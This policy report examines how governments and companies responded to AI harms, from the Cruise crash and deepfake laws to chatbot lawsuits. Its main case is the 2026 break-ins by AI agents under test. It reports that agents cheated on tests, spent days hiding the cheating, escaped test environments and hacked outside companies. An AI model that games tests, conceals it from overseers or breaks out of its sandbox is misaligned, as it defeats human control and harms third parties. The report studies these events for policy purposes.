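Italy's privacy regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether the company had broken the law. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026) explains that OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, so Ireland's regulator had begun overseeing the company's European privacy compliance nine months before the fine. A company can therefore change its regulator partway through an investigation without moving any of its research.

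California's action against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a more lasting effect. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her more than 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's written report to federal regulators left out the dragging, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The company later paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

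In 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, with no end date. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites the danger to the public and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. The DMV left in place Cruise's permit to test cars with a safety driver, so the company could still develop the technology on public roads.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise, its robotaxi business, in December 2024, after investing more than $10 billion in it since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). GM (2024) blamed increasing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and did not mention the accident. But Cruise had spent most of the previous year without driverless service while its competitors grew, so the accident probably contributed.

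The crash helped to end Cruise's robotaxi business, but the industry as a whole recovered easily. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, was providing 500,000 paid rides a week by March 2026, according to eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* (2026). The next month California adopted stricter rules, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must now test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. The same rules expanded the industry's market by allowing heavy driverless trucks in the state.

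The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled quickly on AI voices in robocalls partly because officials were already working on the issue. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice urged them to stay home from the state's primary. The FCC had opened an inquiry into AI voices two months earlier, and 26 state attorneys general had sent comments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) reports that the FCC's chair proposed the ruling a week after the calls, seemingly in response to both the calls and the comments.

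The FCC announced that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, but *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) points out that such calls are still legal if they follow the existing rules for recorded voices, which usually require the recipient's consent. The ruling placed no duties on companies that make voice-cloning software.

The consent requirement was still in force in September 2026, according to the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), but enforcement is weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) notes that illegal callers rarely pay their fines and the government collected none of the penalties it imposed in 2023. The FCC fined the political consultant behind the Biden calls $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges. The ruling is also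 less secure than a law, because the Supreme Court held in 2025 that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the robocall statute. A bill that would write coverage of AI voices into law was still pending in May 2026.

### Laws that followed harm to teenagers

In October 2023, boys at schools in Texas and New Jersey used AI apps to make fake nude images of their classmates. Two of the girls, Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, campaigned for a federal law. The House passed the Take It Down Act 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Since May 2026, websites have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

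The law places no requirements on the companies that build image models. That probably helped it pass, since the burden falls on large platforms, several of which supported it, and on people whom nobody wants to defend. For the same reasons, few groups would gain much from repealing it.

Deepfakes are also harder to stop at the source than robotaxis. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using a public database of AI incidents. Reports of self-driving accidents rose around the fatal Tesla and Uber crashes of 2016 and 2018 and fell back within a year. Adjusted for media attention and the spread of the tools, reports of deepfake incidents rose above their earlier level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months of the study. A few companies run robotaxi fleets, and they need permits to do so, so regulators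 could contact them and get a response. People had copied the deepfake tools thousands of times before any regulator took an interest. The data end four months after the Take It Down Act, too soon to show its effect.

Two teenagers' suicides drew attention to chatbots. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with a companion chatbot from Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had close ties to it. In May 2025 a judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August over his conversations with ChatGPT.

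California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, the companies must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is an AI. People injured by a violation can sue. On the day he signed the law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that might foreseeably encourage self-harm.

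The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, demanded information from seven chatbot companies in September 2025. The inquiry began 16 days after the Raine lawsuit, but it also followed reports that Meta had allowed its chatbots to flirt with children, so the lawsuit may not have been the main cause.

The companies made some changes that no law required. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, and two months later Character.AI stopped letting anyone under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Character.AI's ban went further than SB 243, suggesting that lawsuits and bad publicity can lead a company to restrict a product more than legislation does.

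Lawsuits could also affect how developers test models before release. The Raines allege that OpenAI cut short safety testing of GPT-4o to launch it before a competitor's model. If courts made companies pay damages for rushing tests, developers would have a reason to test for longer, although they could begin training the next model in the meantime.

### Threats from China

Several governments banned or restricted DeepSeek, although it was not known to have injured anyone. The Chinese company released R1, a model nearly as good as the best American ones, on January 20, 2025. Governments worried that Chinese officials could obtain users' data, and security researchers soon found one of the company's databases open to anyone on the internet. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app within ten days, and South Korea stopped new downloads for about ten weeks. Australia, Taiwan and several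 American states banned it from government devices, with no end date.

These measures mostly restricted DeepSeek's own app. R1's weights were public, so other companies could host the model, and Microsoft was offering it through its cloud service nine days after the release. Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. The release thus gave governments a reason to want faster progress at home, even as they restricted a rival's product.

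The espionage campaign depended more on frontier capability than any other case in the table. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few decisions. Anthropic closed the accounts and told the victims. A House committee questioned an Anthropic employee in December, but by the end of the year no government had imposed a restriction in response.

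The likely reasons are that the public did not know who most of the victims were, the culprit was a foreign government, and nearly all the evidence came from Anthropic. Some critics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, suggested that companies were using such reports to win regulation that would hurt their competitors. A developer that promptly discloses an incident may therefore struggle to persuade people to take it seriously, while Cruise suffered badly for hiding one.

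### Laws aimed at frontier developers

Politicians have also tried to regulate the development of frontier models directly. California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 calculations. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size, whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes, but agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

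The laws that followed are milder. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, took effect in January 2026. It protects whistleblowers and, as noted earlier, requires large developers to publish safety plans, but it does not let the state stop a training run. Developers must normally report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list four kinds:

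- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe

New York weakened its RAISE Act before the law's effective date of January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators amend it. The final version drops the ban and adopts California's definition of an incident.

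No single incident appears to have driven any of these three bills. Their sponsors mainly cited researchers' warnings, the companies' own voluntary promises and the lack of a federal law. SB 53 drew on the advice of experts Newsom appointed after the veto. Laboratory findings may have had some influence, because the clause on deception describes behaviour that researchers had seen in tests but that had not hurt anyone. The European Union likewise added duties for developers of general-purpose models to its AI Act after ChatGPT became popular, not after an accident.

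These laws show that politicians will regulate frontier developers without a disaster, but not that a disaster would lead to stricter limits. They would make such limits easier to write, however. SB 53 already defines which developers it covers and which office receives their reports, so legislators could amend it to require approval before training.

The frontier laws may be easier to overturn than the laws protecting children. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a proposed federal law that would override state AI laws but exempt those on child safety.

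### Small harms and unreliable counts

The choice of cases affects the result. All eight are famous, and some are famous partly because a government acted. A list of the most expensive harms would include the fraud against the engineering company Arup, which lost about $25 million in early 2024 after an employee joined a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. That fraud led to no well-known restriction on AI. The delays also depend on the starting date. Congress took 19 months to act on sexual deepfakes if the count starts with the case used here, but more than seven years if it starts in 2017, when women were already complaining about them.

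Six restrictions are also too few to rule out a limit on training after some future harm. Even if 39 percent of all restrictions limited training, a random sample of six would include none that did about one time in 20. These six were not a random sample, so the uncertainty is greater.

The harms were mostly small or thinly spread, and most came from products that customers were already using, so restricting those products was the natural response. None of the eight cases involved a model escaping during a developer's own tests, which is the type of event most likely to direct attention to frontier work.

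A larger dataset would not easily solve these problems, because databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) reports that the OECD's database, one of the best known, recorded about 20 incidents a month in 2018 and a peak of 844 in early 2024. This roughly 42-fold increase could reflect wider use of AI or more interest from journalists, even if each use was no more dangerous than before.

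California requires companies to report every collision during self-driving car tests, which offers a rare chance to check a database built mostly from media reports. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with monthly counts from one such database, the public AI Incident Database. The correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. The number of self-driving car incidents in the database stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024. The number per million miles driven seemed to fall, but the decline could be due to chance.

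Incident databases also differ in what they count. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. An agent that escaped from a test without causing harm would count only in the AI Incident Database.

The reliance on news is less of a drawback for predicting a political reaction. Politicians respond to the harms they hear about, and a database built from news reports at least records those.

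## Responses to the 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test

Before 2026, governments had mostly responded to AI products that customers were already using. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. The break-in hurt nobody, but it came directly from frontier AI development, so it is the best evidence so far on whether such an event leads governments to restrict that development. Over the next five months, companies briefly paused some of their training and made voluntary promises to the White House. Members of Congress held hearings and drafted increasingly strict bills but passed none.

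### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony from Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Painter said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide the cheating. Painter described the attack on Hugging Face as an offshoot of that effort.

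Other developers soon reported similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Meta and Google confirmed intrusions by their models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

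Politicians mostly blamed the companies, as the experiments on blame would suggest. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments", according to her office.

California's SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in, since nobody was killed or injured, though the agents' attempts to hide their cheating might have met the law's separate definition of dangerous deception.

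### From July to December

| Date (2026) | Event | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its agents' role in the break-in | Disclosure |
| July 23 | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the first FRONTIER Act | Proposed laws |
| Late July | Over 1,000 frontier AI employees ask for help to slow development | Open letter |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Voluntary |
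| September 8 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Warning from an insider |
| September 14 | President Trump calls fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax | Opposition |
| September 15–16 | Senators and campaign groups write to Senate leaders | Requests for a law |
| September 20 | OpenAI begins a second pause, which lasts until October 1 | Voluntary |
| Late September | The House leaves for a six-week recess without acting | None |
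| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary |
| September 30 | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue AI" | Hearing |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | Lawsuit |
| November 30 | Anthropic says it has delayed its next model | Voluntary |
| December 3 | The White House announces dates for audits under the Accord | Voluntary |
| December 3 | Senator Adam Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act | Proposed law |

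The only new limits on the companies to take effect by early December were voluntary. The government had paused virus research in 2014 by withholding funding, but it had no funding to withhold from these companies.

Courts could impose binding limits on AI companies sooner than Congress could. On September 29 a legal advocacy group asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, Liu reports. OpenAI says the case has no merit. California has also sued, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The order the advocacy group wants would not stop OpenAI from training its models, but it would affect how the company tests them, because any escape could put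 it in contempt of court.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI first paused some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). Its second pause was broader. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

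The safeguards that followed have lasted longer than the pauses. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also reviews a model before employees start using it and again before release. But OpenAI set these rules itself and can change them at any time.

Anthropic made the largest single delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company postponed pre-training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their alignment and protect their weights from theft. It also moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay,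 so it may not have been a response to the break-ins.

The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), which attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors.

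The earlier formula suggests that these delays slowed the field very little. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic each do a quarter of the world's frontier work, that the August pause stopped half of OpenAI's share, and that pre-training makes up a third of Anthropic's. The world then lost 1.75 days of work to OpenAI's first pause, 2.75 days to its second and 3.5 days to Anthropic's delay, or eight days in total before any catch-up. The shares are invented, but doubling them would raise the loss to only about two weeks. Competitors also kept working. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

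### Government review before release

The Trump administration was already reviewing frontier models before the July break-in. In May the president cancelled the signing of an executive order on these reviews because he disliked the draft. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and he did not want to endanger that lead. The draft would have given the government 90 days to examine a model. PPC Land reports that the version he signed in June allows 30 days and that companies take part voluntarily.

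The review may be harder to refuse in practice than it sounds. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before release, would in effect formalise what the administration does now. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also wants a law that sets more procedures for the testing he says the administration does informally.

A dispute in June gave companies a reason to cooperate with voluntary reviews, because it showed that the government could take a product off the market within days. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of Anthropic's new models, the Commerce Department placed export controls on that model and another. Roll Call reports that the controls covered only foreign nationals, but that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. The department lifted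 the controls before the end of the month.

This review affects a model's release, so it would not have prevented the break-ins, which happened while companies were still testing. The Accord of September 29 addresses the problem more directly. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The vice president presented it as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

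The Accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. They also promised minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", wording that closely matches the summer's incidents.

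But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The Accord also depends on a president who has called the danger a hoax, and he or a successor could abandon it without a vote in Congress.

### Why Congress did not act

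Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). A company that ignored a shutdown order from the Department of Homeland Security could have to pay up to $20 million a day, or about $600 million a month, which a leading developer could afford for a while. The bill would help the government stop a runaway agent, but it would not prevent the developer from training a stronger one.

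House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Interest rose again after September 8, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that AI could threaten human survival. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that several new bipartisan efforts began within a week. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their bill to have the government test advanced AI, writing that the break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do. The break-ins gave them a new argument for a bill they had introduced a year earlier, much as Kingdon's theory predicts.

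A letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) also cited both the break-ins and the insiders' warnings, and asked the Senate for mandatory standards and independent audits. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called the loss of control over agents a sign of worse threats to come.

Republican leaders were much less worried. Trump wrote that AI needed no guardrails except a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, saw no proposal ready for a vote.

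Supporters of regulation also disagreed about what they wanted. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes three competing ideas: Kennedy's kill switch, Hawley's safety bill and a ban on superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders favoured. Kennedy's bill would leave companies in control of the switch. In September, none of the three was the clear favourite.

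### The argument about China

Johnson's main objection to a moratorium was that the United States would "lose our edge to China". Senators from both parties raised the same concern at the September 30 hearing. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if America did. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place".

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents disrupt its economy and society. That is a good reason to expect China to control how people and companies use agents, but a weaker reason to expect it to limit training, because the government could strictly control public use of agents and still want its laboratories to build the strongest models in the world.

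The China argument is also much stronger against a long American pause, which could help Chinese developers catch up, than against requiring a company to secure its test environment or hire an auditor, which would cause little delay. Opponents who cite China against every kind of regulation therefore treat small delays as if they were long ones. The argument has still been effective. Trump gave it as his reason for rejecting the stricter draft order in May, although investors and a former White House adviser had also lobbied against that draft.

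China's response is less clear. Trump wrote in September that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but he was arguing against American regulation at the time. During Xi's state visit that month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help each government learn quickly about an escaped agent, and perhaps check later whether the other was keeping an agreement, but it wouldn't slow anyone's research.

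The European Union's AI Act already covered frontier developers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. Legislators chose the enforcement date in 2024, so the new powers were not a response to the break-ins, though they took effect within weeks of them. Lawyers disagree about how far the rules cover unreleased models.

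### Three bills for frontier developers

By December, members of Congress had three detailed bills to choose from. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber | House | Senate | House, as a discussion draft |
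| Who would test models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside companies |
| Release | Government could block a dangerous model | Company would need approval first | Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous model |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | No | No | Yes |
| Republican sponsors | None | None | One |

The SAFE AI Act would restrict frontier work most. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, could make companies set and obey limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on the inputs used to build them, which could include computing power. The office could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated research. Another provision would make developers liable when their models take unintended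 actions against outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face.

The FRONTIER Act has become less friendly to industry since July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, presented the original as a way to focus oversight on the largest developers, with independent audits and incident reports. That version would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since written a version that would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not signed on to it, though the two are still talking. Like the environmental bills that Kahn studied, Trahan's version may have become harder to pass as it became more ambitious.

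Even the SAFE AI Act does not itself set a binding limit. Officials would have to decide what rate of growth in capabilities is too fast and how to measure it, and companies would probably challenge their decisions in court. Because of the act's 18-month delay, its main rules would not have applied until January 2028 even if Congress had passed it on the day of OpenAI's disclosure.

### How much the break-ins caused

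The break-ins were one of several reasons for politicians to worry about AI in 2026. Each measure's content gives a rough idea of what caused it.

OpenAI's pauses, the lawsuits and the Accord's promise to control models' access to outside systems all address the behaviour of escaped agents. Most of them probably would not have happened without the incidents. Government review before release already existed, and the June export controls were a response to weak safeguards on a product.

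The SAFE AI Act's growth limits and Anthropic's waiting period, which both limit self-improvement, are the measures most likely to slow frontier work. They seem to be responses more to rapid gains in AI capability than to the break-in at Hugging Face. The obvious remedy for break-ins is stronger barriers around tests, which a company could build without slowing its training. Anthropic had also said, only weeks before its announcement, that it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

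Insiders' warnings seem to explain much of the timing. Congress had known about the break-in for seven weeks when Coxon resigned, and the number of new proposals rose within days of the resignation. But the insiders might have attracted less attention if nobody had seen an agent escape. Over 1,000 of their coworkers had already signed an open letter in late July, described by Lifland and colleagues, that asked the government to support an international effort to pace AI development, but the letter had less effect on Congress.

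The midterm elections kept House members away from Washington for six weeks when interest was high, but they also gave control of the next Congress to Democrats, who have proposed most of the stricter rules. Many voters objected to data centres for reasons other than rogue agents. Limits on construction could eventually slow training more than any of the voluntary promises, and AI shares fell sharply after the election partly because investors feared such limits. Counting those limits as a reaction to the break-ins would greatly overstate the effect of the incidents.

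### Whether the opportunity has passed

Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged in mid-September that the chance to act before the election had essentially gone. Kennedy told them that passing an AI bill would probably be impossible even in the weeks after the election. Events have mostly supported that view. Congress was most active for about two weeks, and then the White House offered the Accord, which gave hesitant members a reason to wait. By early December, lawmakers were also spending much of their time on allegations that Nvidia's chips had reached China.

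Other observers think the pressure is still growing. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote in October that the policy window still felt wide open. He worried that a weak law could close it, citing a draft circulated by Anthropic that he considered weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI in the near future, either because progress alarms them or because incidents keep happening.

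The strongest evidence of continuing pressure is that the bills became stricter between July and December, when, under Downs's cycle, interest should have been fading. The mass-shooting studies are a reason for caution, because an increase in bills often did not lead to stricter laws. None of the three bills has yet come to a vote in either chamber, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them when the new Congress meets in January. Lieu has already suggested that Democratic leaders create a bipartisan House committee on AI.

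If pressure is building, the House will probably vote on a frontier bill in the first half of 2027 even without another incident. A vote only after a new break-in would suggest that the first reaction had faded. Either way, to become law, a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

California may act sooner. On December 7 its lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The moratorium could restrict frontier work directly, because several leading developers do much of their research in the state. But they could move some of that research elsewhere, and the Justice Department already has orders to challenge state AI laws in court.

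## Polls, forecasts and crisis exercises about a future AI disaster

Most Americans already say they want AI to slow down, so a moratorium like California's would probably start with public support. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55 to 77 percent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. Unlike the history of oil rigs and reactors, these answers concern the future directly, but respondents didn't have to give anything up to support a slowdown.

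### What the 2026 polls asked

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on how the question is worded. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. Only 12 percent chose "stop" in a poll that month for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which gave no end point. A pause probably attracts more support if people know what would end it.

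AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. This result doesn't show whether they want the government to limit how AI is trained or only how it is used.

| Pollster | Dates (2026) | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
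| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace or speed up? | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
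| Economist/YouGov | October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

Overall opinion hardly changed after the summer's break-ins. The Economist/YouGov poll had also found 71 percent saying "too quickly" in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reported 63 percent, close to AP-NORC's September figure, although Pew also offered a "not sure" option.

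Democrats and Republicans moved apart on the pace of AI. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* reports that in May, 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October the figures were 82 and 59 percent, which widened the gap from 9 points to 23. Part of this increase could be due to chance, because the sample for each party is small, or to the October figures covering only registered voters. But the two September polls with party figures also found gaps of more than 20 points, compared with 10 in January.

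President Trump's September rejection of a slowdown, during an election campaign, probably explains the split better than the break-ins do. If the split hardens, the studies of gun votes suggest that a later disaster would change few minds in Congress. It may not have hardened yet, since few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

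Support for a pause also predates the break-ins. In 2023, YouGov found that about 60 percent of Americans would support a pause in some kinds of AI development. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* put support at 67 percent in the summer of 2025, with 16 percent opposed. That October, 64 percent wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe, according to *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits. In September 2026, more than two-thirds of likely voters backed a proposal by Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, Common Dreams reports.

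Most Americans have told pollsters for more than three years that they favour a pause, but the government has not imposed one. Since most people already support one, a disaster would need to make them care enough to vote on it.

### How much people care

Many people who say AI might be deadly don't act as if they believe it. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a September poll in which 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17 percent thought it almost certain. Yet *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites an October poll in which fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote. Someone who was nearly sure that AI would destroy humanity would presumably name it as their top issue, so many of the 17 percent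 were probably expressing unease rather than a firm belief.

Americans' feelings about AI seem to be getting stronger. The share who say they are angry about it rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

Opposition to data centres has had more practical effect than support for a pause, because local officials can refuse permission to build a data centre but have no similar way to block a training run in one that is already open. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a count of at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026.

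### Whether support would survive the costs

In June, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It tried to make its questions harder by pairing most policies with the strongest objection to them. Asked to choose between two options at a time, respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21, and a temporary ban to no rules by 63 to 17.

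Most voters seem to think a ban is better than nothing but worse than standards. After a disaster, public demand for a halt to training could fall sharply once Congress offered a testing law instead.

Voters also say they would risk America's lead over China for AI safety. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even at that risk in April 2026. In *Fox News Poll*, Balara (2025) reports that eight in ten voters chose a careful approach over rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China highly important.

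But an argument about China can shift opinion. In an older poll, America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, asked people how fast the country should develop AI, then asked again after telling them to consider the threat of China leading the field. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 percent, although half of voters still preferred limits. A real campaign against a moratorium would repeat that argument for months. It could also point to costs to voters themselves, such as smaller pensions after a fall in AI shares.

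### Measuring the effect of an imagined disaster

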